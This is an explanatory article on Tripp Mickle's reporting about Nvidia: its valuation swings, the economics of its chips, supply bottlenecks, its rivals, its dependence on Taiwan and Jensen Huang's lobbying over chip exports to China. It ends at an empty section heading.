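# Tripp Mickle's reporting on Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the AI chip boom

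## Who is Tripp Mickle, and how has he reported Nvidia's rise?

Tripp Mickle covers Silicon Valley for The New York Times. He worked earlier as a sportswriter, then wrote about Apple, Google and other technology companies for The Wall Street Journal. In 2023 he still covered Apple at the Times, according to buresund.se's *Tripp Mickle*, which also lists an English degree from Wake Forest University and a master's from Columbia University's journalism school. His book, *After Steve: How Apple Became a Trillion-Dollar Company and Lost Its Soul*, is about Apple after the death of its co-founder Steve Jobs. In November 2026, *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) printed part of an interview with Mickle and a colleague. By then his title was Silicon Valley reporter, and he had spent more than a year reporting on a single company, Nvidia.

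Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the chips that companies use to build and run most large AI models. In October 2025 it became the first listed company with a market value above $5 trillion. In early December 2026 its market value was about $3.3 trillion, after a month in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned.

### The chips and what they do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs for video games, where a computer must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second and can calculate each one independently. AI models also need many simple calculations that can be done in parallel. A language model consists mostly of very large tables of numbers, called parameters. To process a word, the computer multiplies the numbers representing the word by the numbers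 in one table after another and adds up the results. A table with 10,000 rows and columns requires 100 million multiplications, and a chip can do nearly all of them in parallel. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores suited to long chains of varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers. People in the industry use "AI accelerator" for any chip designed or adapted for this work, and "compute" for the amount of calculation available to build or run a model.

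CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. A programmer writes one small routine, and CUDA runs copies of it across thousands of cores. Nvidia also supplies libraries that its engineers have tuned for the operations AI uses most. Since CUDA's release in 2007, researchers and companies have built a lot of code on those libraries. A customer who moves to another maker's chip has to adapt, test and retune that code, so switching can be expensive even if the new chip is cheaper.

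The chips do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training builds a model by having it predict the next word in a text, working out how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjusting all the parameters slightly, and repeating this over trillions of words. Inference runs the finished model for users, with the parameters fixed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every word fragment, and inference about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as the finished model would use to process 30 trillion fragments for users. The developer pays for training once per model, while the cost of inference grows with every user and every longer answer. Demand for chips for training depends on how many companies are racing to build models, and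 demand for inference depends on how much people use them.

Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics cards for gamers, according to Magzter's *The New King of Tech*, a review of Stephen Witt's biography of Huang, *The Thinking Machine*. Huang then spent more than a decade pushing parallel computing, the splitting of one task among many processors, despite Wall Street's doubts. "Everyone who tried to make it into a business had failed," he recalls in Witt's book. Parallel computing found its market in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two Nvidia gaming cards and won the field's best-known contest by a wide margin. Nvidia focused its chips and software on such networks, and was ready when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

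### From $1 trillion to $5 trillion, and back

Nvidia's value first reached $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, days after the company forecast quarterly sales more than 50% above what analysts expected. It passed $3 trillion in June 2024 and crossed that line in both directions several times over the next eleven months. One of the falls came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that it had reportedly built for a fraction of the usual cost and with fewer advanced chips. Business Standard wrote that this went against the accepted wisdom that better AI required ever more of Nvidia's hardware. Fortune (2025) counted 41 trading days between Nvidia's reaching $3 trillion on 13 May 2025 and $4 trillion on 9 July, and another 79 before it reached $5 trillion.

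Mickle reported on 29 October 2025 that Nvidia had reached a valuation of $5 trillion. *Nvidia hits $5 trillion valuation* gave the underlying cause as the AI boom that ChatGPT had set off, in which Nvidia's chips were the most essential and most expensive component. Mickle put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 90%. He attributed that day's rise of almost 3% to investors' hopes that Nvidia would resume chip sales to China, which had stopped over the summer. President Trump, who was travelling through Asia, had signalled that Nvidia would figure in trade talks with China.

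Other reporters weighted the causes differently. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Becomes First $5 Trillion Firm as AI Rally Picks Up Steam* (2025) credited Huang's "spree of deals" to supply companies such as Nokia, Samsung and Hyundai. A day earlier Huang had disclosed $500 billion in chip orders, according to OPB's *AI chipmaker Nvidia is the first $5 trillion company* (2025). The accounts are compatible because they cover different periods. Hopes about China can explain the 3% rise, worth about $150 billion, on the day Nvidia passed $5 trillion, but not much of the $1 trillion it had added in four months. Later growth has not depended on those hopes either. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter that ends in January 2027, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

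Mickle's article also cited a calculation by Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, that spending on data centres accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, and that without it the economy would have grown by 0.1%. This is an accounting figure, and the economy would not necessarily have stood still without that spending, since some of the money and labour would have gone elsewhere. Mickle took it as a warning to investors that the stock market was coming to depend on a few technology companies that were spending heavily on an unproven technology. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm, told him that optimism was "unbridled" and that "the usefulness of AI is still limited today". A Bloomberg columnist, quoted the same evening in Semafor's *Nvidia hits $5 trillion valuation* (2025), wrote that Nvidia had become "a potential $5 trillion single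 point of failure".

On 30 March 2026 Nvidia's shares were down 11% since January, as investors questioned the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia hits its first record since May, within $300B of $6T*, reported that the shares recovered to a record in May and set another on 2 October, when the company was worth about $5.7 trillion. Four days later Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) attributed the rally to a strong revenue outlook and the largest share buyback in history.

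Huang then resigned on 12 November. By 20 November the company was worth roughly $3 trillion. It regained nearly $1 trillion on the 23rd, the day the board reinstated him, according to Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026). But the gain did not last, and during trading on 4 December the shares were down 9.14% on the day, at $136.81. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) put the company's value at that price at $3.30 trillion. The immediate reason for the fall was news that Nvidia would file its quarterly report late with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

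### What investors paid for each dollar of profit

A company's market capitalisation can rise because it earns more, or because investors pay more for each dollar it earns. The two multiply:

value = yearly profit × price paid per dollar of yearly profit

One way to separate them is to use four times the latest quarter's net income as a rough yearly profit. The figures in the last two rows come from Nvidia's results, published on 17 November 2026, which compare the newest quarter with the one a year earlier. The 2023 figures come from its results for the quarter that ended in April of that year.

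| Date | Market value | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly net income | Value per dollar of yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | $1.0 trillion | $7.2 billion | $2.0 billion | about $122 |
| 29 October 2025 | $5.05 trillion | $57.0 billion | $31.9 billion | about $40 |
| 4 December 2026 | $3.30 trillion | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion | about $13 |

Between the first two dates, Nvidia's value rose about fivefold and its profit nearly sixteenfold, so the price investors paid per dollar of profit fell by two thirds. Profit growth therefore more than accounts for the rise to $5 trillion.

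Starting in May 2023 makes this result look somewhat stronger than it is. Investors were already paying for expected profits, and net income tripled to $6.2 billion in the next quarter. Measured against that quarter, the starting price was about $40 per dollar of profit, the same as in October 2025, so the rise still came from earnings.

In the following year, profit doubled again and the value fell by a third. The scandal around Huang caused some of that fall, but investors had grown cautious before it broke. In early October, when the shares were at a record high, Bloomberg described the valuation as near multi-year lows. A low price per dollar of current profit usually means buyers doubt the profit will last.

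Nvidia told the SEC that it had a "material weakness" in its internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors out of a company's accounts. It blamed senior managers who had failed to set an appropriate tone and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that Nvidia also considers the accounting firm PwC's audit of those controls no longer valid. Weak controls do not necessarily mean the figures are wrong, and Nvidia has not withdrawn the November results. They remain provisional until it files the full report, which it has promised to do within the extension period.

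### Where the customers' money comes from

If profit explains Nvidia's rise, it matters whether that profit will last. The main doubt about the boom concerns Nvidia's investments in companies that buy its chips. Critics call this circular finance, arguing that the money Nvidia invests comes back as revenue and makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is.

The best-known case is OpenAI. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in the company as part of a partnership to add at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia data centres. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia would pay about $10 billion as each gigawatt came into service and receive OpenAI shares in return. The month before, Huang had told analysts that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment.

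On those numbers, Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for shares. OpenAI, or a cloud company building on its behalf, adds at least $25 billion from other sources and buys $35 billion of Nvidia systems, which Nvidia records as revenue. At its usual gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia keeps about $26 billion after the cost of making the equipment. That is more than twice its investment, and it still owns the shares.

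Nvidia's own money would cover less than a third of the purchase, so the plan needed outside investors and lenders who believed in OpenAI. If OpenAI could not cover its costs, Nvidia would lose a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. A smaller deal followed in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia.

Nvidia responded to the criticism in a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts. It wrote that it did not rely on vendor financing, or lending customers money to buy its products, to increase revenue, and that its investments in other companies were small compared with its sales. The claim about investments is weaker now, because a $30 billion investment equals about 25 percent of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter.

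The circular-finance charge applies most directly to the smaller and faster-growing part of Nvidia's data-centre business. secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), shows that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the same quarter's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres. They have large profits from other businesses and do not need Nvidia's money. The charge applies to them only indirectly, to the extent that they buy chips to rent to AI companies that depend on investors' money. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that includes specialised AI clouds, industry and other firms, and it had nearly tripled in a year. Companies in this group include CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips and in which Nvidia has invested.

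Investors already treat these companies as linked. On 4 December 2026, the day Nvidia's shares fell over its late filing, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. Shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and shares in CoreWeave and two similar companies also fell, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

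In October 2025, weeks before Nvidia reached a market value of $5 trillion, Bank of England officials warned of a growing risk that technology shares inflated by AI could fall sharply (Associated Press, 2025). Nvidia's shares now cost about $13 per dollar of yearly profit, down from $40, but the lower price offers little protection if the profit depends on investors' money.

Nvidia has also made large commitments to suppliers based on its customers' orders. These commitments rose in the latest quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, equal to nine months of revenue at the rate it forecasts. If those customers could no longer raise the money to buy, Nvidia would still have to honour or renegotiate the commitments.

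## Why are AI chips scarce, and can rivals weaken Nvidia's position?

Nvidia has signed such large supply contracts because its suppliers cannot make parts as fast as its customers want to buy finished systems. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. Customers' own forecasts pointed to growth of 100%, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion of equipment. Nvidia has since raised its forecast to roughly 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). The remaining gap of 25 percentage points is still worth about $103 billion, based on the $411 billion in revenue that analysts expected for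 the current year.

That figure may be too high, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, and Nvidia has a reason to advertise unmet demand. But resellers see the shortage too. A director at a large reseller told Martin that business customers might wait eight to 12 months for equipment.

### Where the supply chain is tight

Design, the first step in the chain, does not limit supply. Nvidia began volume shipments of its newest system, Vera Rubin, in the third quarter and has already scheduled successors for 2027 and 2028.

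Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. Its main foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers in hundreds of steps that take months. A new plant takes years to build, so TSMC cannot respond quickly when orders jump.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. AI depends on this memory because the processor must keep fetching the model's parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters and occupies 100 gigabytes, the processor has to read all of it to produce one word fragment. Memory that delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second allows 80 reads a second, while memory that delivers 500 allows five. One read can serve many users at once, but slow memory would still leave an expensive processor idle.

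Memory is the scarcest input in late 2026. Only three companies, including Samsung and SK Hynix, supply it to Nvidia. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July, mainly because of memory purchases, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Kress told analysts that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% around the end of 2026, before Nvidia's own price increases took effect.

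Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC mounts both on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring, and the assembly sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Substrate capacity will take time to grow. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand its dedicated capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, but Kinsus does not aim to have the additional capacity until the third quarter of 2028.

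Manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the packaged chips into servers. Vera Rubin comes as a cabinet of 72 GPUs that work as one machine, so a delay in any component can hold up a system worth millions of dollars. One reseller told Martin that Dell and MSI quoted waits of 12 to 16 weeks for servers, while Supermicro, which had bought stock in advance, could ship some models in about two.

Huang told analysts in August that customers often had to secure land, power and an empty building for the finished machines two or three years ahead. Electricity therefore limits what companies can plan for 2028 and 2029 more than what they can install now. Specialised AI clouds were still on course to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

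Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028. In Huang's words, "everybody is really running flat out".

### What a shortage means for AI developers

The number of chips a developer has determines how large a model it can train in a given time. As an illustration, take 100,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. A training run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds:

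100,000 chips × (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 100 times what it would take to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments.

With half the chips, the developer could do the same training in 180 days and finish three months late. It could also finish on time, after 90 days, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a somewhat weaker model. Because operations grow with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, cutting each by about 30% would halve the operations needed.

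The choice is harder in practice because developers use the same chips to serve paying customers and to test new training methods. Better methods can make up for some missing chips, as DeepSeek's low-cost chatbot suggested in 2025. Kress, speaking for Nvidia, which sells compute to the leading AI companies, told analysts that compute limited those companies' growth, not technology or customer demand.

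### Mickle's investigation of the dependence on Taiwan

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which China regards as its territory, would cause a far worse chip shortage than the present one. About 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, come from the island, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. On 24 February 2026 the Times published Mickle's investigation into why American technology companies had remained so dependent on Taiwan, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. He reviewed documents, visited chip plants and interviewed more than 60 people, according to the Times's note on its methods, reproduced in a Motley Fool forum thread, *Looming Taiwan chip disaster*.

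The main new document was a confidential 2022 report that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, had commissioned from the consulting firm McKinsey. It estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US economic output by 11%, twice the drop in the 2008 recession, and China's by 16%. Many large US technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses would break down.

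Mickle also reported that in autumn 2021 the White House invited chip company chiefs to a classified briefing, where officials warned that a blockade or invasion could stop production. The executives were sceptical because the press had already reported much of the information and they doubted that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would do such damage to China's own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told executives that the invasion showed countries would seize territory even if it hurt their economies.

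The directors of the CIA and of national intelligence gave another briefing in July 2023. Huang, Tim Cook of Apple and Lisa Su of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) attended in person, and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm joined by video. The directors told them China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Cook later told officials he slept "with one eye open". Even so, the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, according to six people close to the industry.

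Companies had mostly commercial reasons for not ordering chips from US plants. Those chips cost over 25% more, and the ones from TSMC's Arizona plants were a generation behind its best in Taiwan. Customers doubted that Intel and Samsung, the alternatives to TSMC, could catch up. Manufacturers would not build US plants without orders, and a company that placed orders alone would have higher costs than its competitors. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey summed up the executives' thinking as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed".

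Nvidia and TSMC declined to comment. An Intel spokesperson told Mickle that early feedback from potential customers had been encouraging. John Neuffer, who heads the trade group, argued that the industry was in a better position than a few years earlier and that new plants take time.

The evidence that executives received warnings is strong because Mickle had several sources for each briefing, though he does not name them. The economic figures are less certain because they come from models of an event with no close precedent. Mickle reports that many defence planners doubt China could move as early as 2027.

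Under pressure from President Trump's tariff threats, Nvidia agreed to buy more chips from Arizona, and TSMC committed another $100 billion to building plants there. In October 2025, Huang visited Phoenix to celebrate Nvidia's first US-made AI chip. Mickle pointed out that the chip was unfinished and had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Even with $200 billion of planned spending on plants, the United States would make only about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, roughly the same share as in 2020. Nvidia is also still adding capacity in Taiwan, where Kinsus will make its additional substrates in Taoyuan.

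### AMD, Google, Amazon and OpenAI

Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan does little to help its main rivals, because TSMC also makes the AI chips that AMD, Google and Amazon design. Mickle reported in October 2025 that Nvidia's competitors together had less than a tenth of the AI chip market. Sales figures understate the competition, though, because when Google uses its own chips in its data centres, it buys fewer from Nvidia without selling any.

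AMD is the competitor most similar to Nvidia. It sells GPUs to any customer, for both training and inference, and has its own alternative to CUDA. Its biggest orders come from OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips starting in the second half of 2026, and Meta, which agreed to the same amount in February 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as the installations proceed. AMD is therefore using its shares to win business, much as Nvidia invests in its customers.

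AMD started far behind Nvidia. Its data-centre division, which also sells ordinary server processors, had revenue of $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's had about $51 billion in the quarter that ended a month later. Mickle's Taiwan investigation presents AMD as another company that depends on TSMC. He reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, later promised to make more chips in the United States. The article does not discuss Google's, Amazon's or OpenAI's chips.

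Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a custom chip, one that a company designs for its own workloads. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, so a company can build a leading model without Nvidia. Google also rents TPUs to others. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use up to one million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

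Amazon's Trainium also does both kinds of work, despite its name. Anthropic is again the best-known customer, and in October 2025 Amazon opened a group of data centres for it with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. That month Amazon put combined annual sales of Trainium and its general-purpose Graviton processors at more than $10 billion, an amount Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in about every eight days.

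OpenAI is developing a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into products. The two companies announced in October 2025 that they would install 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators between late 2026 and the end of 2029. On Nvidia's August call, Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, noted that OpenAI had just claimed Jalapeño was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang replied that many custom chips did only inference, for one cloud or one service.

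OpenAI compared its chip with a generation that Nvidia was already replacing. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces output at one thirty-fifth of the cost of its most recent Blackwell system. Both companies were describing their own chips, so their figures don't establish which is cheaper to run.

Rivals can enter the market for inference chips more easily than the market for training chips. A company that runs one model for millions of users can design a chip around that model, while a training chip must support methods that researchers keep changing. Nvidia has itself turned to a specialised design, hiring the team behind Groq, a maker of inference chips, and licensing its technology. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang argued that Nvidia's GPUs still covered the whole range of inference better than any other system, but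 that Groq's design could extend that range where customers wanted extremely fast answers. A year earlier he had presented GPUs as sufficient for the whole range.

### Do software and supply contracts protect Nvidia?

Huang's case for a lasting advantage starts with CUDA and the many programs written for it. Customers can use the same Nvidia system to prepare data, train a model and run it, and can rent it to someone else if their plans change. He also argues that about half of Nvidia's data-centre business comes from customers who want a complete system and don't want to design chips. Nvidia is also adding to its software. In September 2026 it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models, for $12.9 billion (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*).

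Nvidia's software advantage is weakest with its largest customers, because adapting code is mostly a one-off cost. If moving a company's programs to a chip that is 20% cheaper costs $200 million, the move pays for itself once the company would otherwise have spent $1 billion on Nvidia's chips. Most companies will never spend that much. The five largest hyperscalers expect to invest a combined total of nearly $800 billion in 2026, which on average is $1 billion each every few days.

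Nvidia's supply contracts also help it by reserving capacity that rivals could otherwise use. Rival accelerators need the same kinds of memory and packaging, often from the same suppliers. In August, Nvidia reported $279 billion in supply commitments, of which $267 billion fell due by January 2029. Debora Shoquist, who runs Nvidia's operations, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage". These contracts are a smaller obstacle to Google and Amazon, which can afford long contracts of their own, than to a start-up.

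So far the largest buyers are adding other chips without giving up Nvidia's. Amazon is installing 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, even though it has its own chip, Trainium. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the customers best able to design their own chips, rose 23% in the latest quarter, from $48.7 billion to $60.1 billion, while its other data-centre sales rose 18%. Kerravala, who has long argued that Nvidia's systems, software and supply chain are its real protection, concluded in November that this view was holding up. Hyperscalers had put Vera Rubin into operation in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

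These figures don't measure customers' loyalty, because during a shortage a company that buys a million TPUs may still take every Nvidia chip it can get. Their loyalty will be clearer when supply catches up and buyers can turn down the more expensive option. OpenAI's announced plans for AMD, Broadcom and Trainium chips add up to 18 gigawatts, while Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned use of Nvidia systems at about 12. If OpenAI carries out all these plans, Nvidia will supply less than half of the combined capacity. Huang was cautious in his own prediction, telling analysts that the AI companies would use Nvidia for "a lot of their computing" for a long time.

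Nvidia also uses financial commitments, along with software and supply, to defend its position. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, $150 billion more than its commitments to suppliers alone. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to secure a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio for OpenAI. OpenAI will lease the data centres for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, may fill them only with Nvidia's equipment. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia is liable for part of the cost. In return, Nvidia has largely kept rival chips, including Jalapeño, out of one of OpenAI's biggest sites.

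## How has Mickle portrayed Jensen Huang and his lobbying in Washington?

Nvidia needs permission from two governments to sell its AI chips in China, where contracts and software have not secured its position. Huang has taken on the job of winning that permission himself, and Mickle's reporting on him since 2025 mostly shows him doing this. He briefs presidents, testifies to Congress and, in the Taiwan investigation, receives a classified warning from the CIA.

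### Huang at Nvidia and in public

In 2023 Huang had 40 direct reports, held no one-to-one meetings with them and made no long-term plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's Unusual Nvidia Management Style Doesn't Include Long-Term Plans or Reports*. In public he wears a black leather jacket, black T-shirt and black jeans, and Fortune (2024) described him as self-deprecating and folksy in interviews. Few people outside the industry knew him in 2022. Three years later he was drawing crowds of more than 10,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Jensen Huang*.

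Huang used to leave politics to others, but he became Nvidia's chief lobbyist after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Liu and Ma's *Jensen Huang Used to Delegate Politics*. He met Trump at the White House on 31 January (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*). Huang said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later phoned to tell him that Nvidia was "a national treasure" and that he should call whenever he needed the president. He added that officials had been available every time he called, according to The New Republic's *Trump's New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. By June 2026 he was saying that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", as quoted in the headline of Boak (2026), *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*.

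Huang has been generous with praise and money in return. When reporters asked whether Nvidia had helped pay for Trump's new White House ballroom, he said he was "incredibly proud and delighted" to contribute, Quartz reported. But five sources, including a White House official, said he had a reputation among Trump's allies for being "heavy handed" and going over the heads of senior officials, according to Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump*.

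### How Huang got the H20 back on sale

The campaign Mickle described in July 2025 concerned Nvidia's H20 chip. In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by designing slower ones that stayed under the limits. The H20 can do about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H200, a chip Nvidia sells elsewhere. But it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, not far below the H200's 4,800. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for inference, which is often limited by memory speed.

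In April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, as the administration prepared to restrict the H20. Two sources said afterwards that the White House had put the plan on hold, according to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. Days later, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and supply commitments.

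Mickle's account, excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, follows Huang after that defeat. Mickle calls him a "globe-trotting negotiator" who travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and charmed reporters in Washington. Huang also courted White House officials who quietly supported global business despite Trump's tough talk on trade with China.

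Huang's main ally in Washington was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Both men wanted to loosen Biden's chip limits. According to *How Nvidia beat the AI chip ban*, AI Exec's newsletter summary of Mickle's article, they first helped secure a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and then argued that American technology should be the world's standard.

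In July Huang met Trump in the Oval Office for nearly an hour, while Sacks sat nearby and supported Huang. Huang argued that the United States was making a grave mistake by leaving the huge Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. On a podcast recorded in Washington that week, he compared American technology to the dollar, a standard on which every country builds. By the end of the meeting Trump had said that Nvidia's chips could return to China, and Nvidia announced the change within days.

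Mickle based his account of the meeting on two anonymous sources familiar with it. In public, Lutnick instead linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets to American companies. Both explanations can be true, since Huang gave Trump an argument for a concession that was also useful in the talks. The timing suggests that the meeting mattered, but it cannot show whether Trump would have allowed the sales without the meeting.

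Trump's view of Huang had changed. At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July, with Huang in the audience, Trump said he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia to create competition, "before I learned the facts here". Mukherjee (2025) reported in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* that Huang said in his own session that America's unique advantage was President Trump.

### The government's share and the H200

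In August 2025 Trump agreed to license Nvidia's H20 sales in China if the company gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Razdan of the South China Morning Post reported that Trump said he had negotiated this personally with Huang, whom he called a "brilliant guy". *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China* quoted Trump dismissing the chip as "obsolete" and called the arrangement legally dubious. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export law forbids charging fees for licence applications.

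The deal brought in very little. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

Huang then sought permission for a better chip. Brown (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* that Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators on 3 December 2025, and said he supported export controls but China would not accept degraded chips. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) saw the approval as a sign of Huang's growing power and closeness to Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations,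 who gave another reason for the approval: Trump had concluded that the security risk was lower because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already offered systems of comparable performance.

Some reports date the H200 approval to December 2025 and others, including Semafor, to January 2026. Trump announced the policy in December, and in January the Commerce Department issued the rule that put it into effect, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The rule lets officials review applications case by case. The government's share rose to 25%, and the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as an import tariff.

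### Beijing's refusal

China then declined to take most of the chips. By mid-May 2026 Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Chip Briefing's *Daily*. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month at the last minute, boarding in Alaska. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not been a major topic.

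The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

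Nvidia ended H200 chip sales to China on 17 November, five days after Huang resigned. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, announced the decision. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported that licensed chips had brought in $2.4 billion from China in the latest quarter. That was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, whereas China had accounted for 13% in 2024.

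The day before, the Commerce Department had released a rule that could cost Nvidia much more. Chinese companies can use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

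H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is therefore far below the size of a large training cluster. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except those to American-owned customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. Kress said unmet demand for newer chips would make up for the loss.

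### Who supplies China now?

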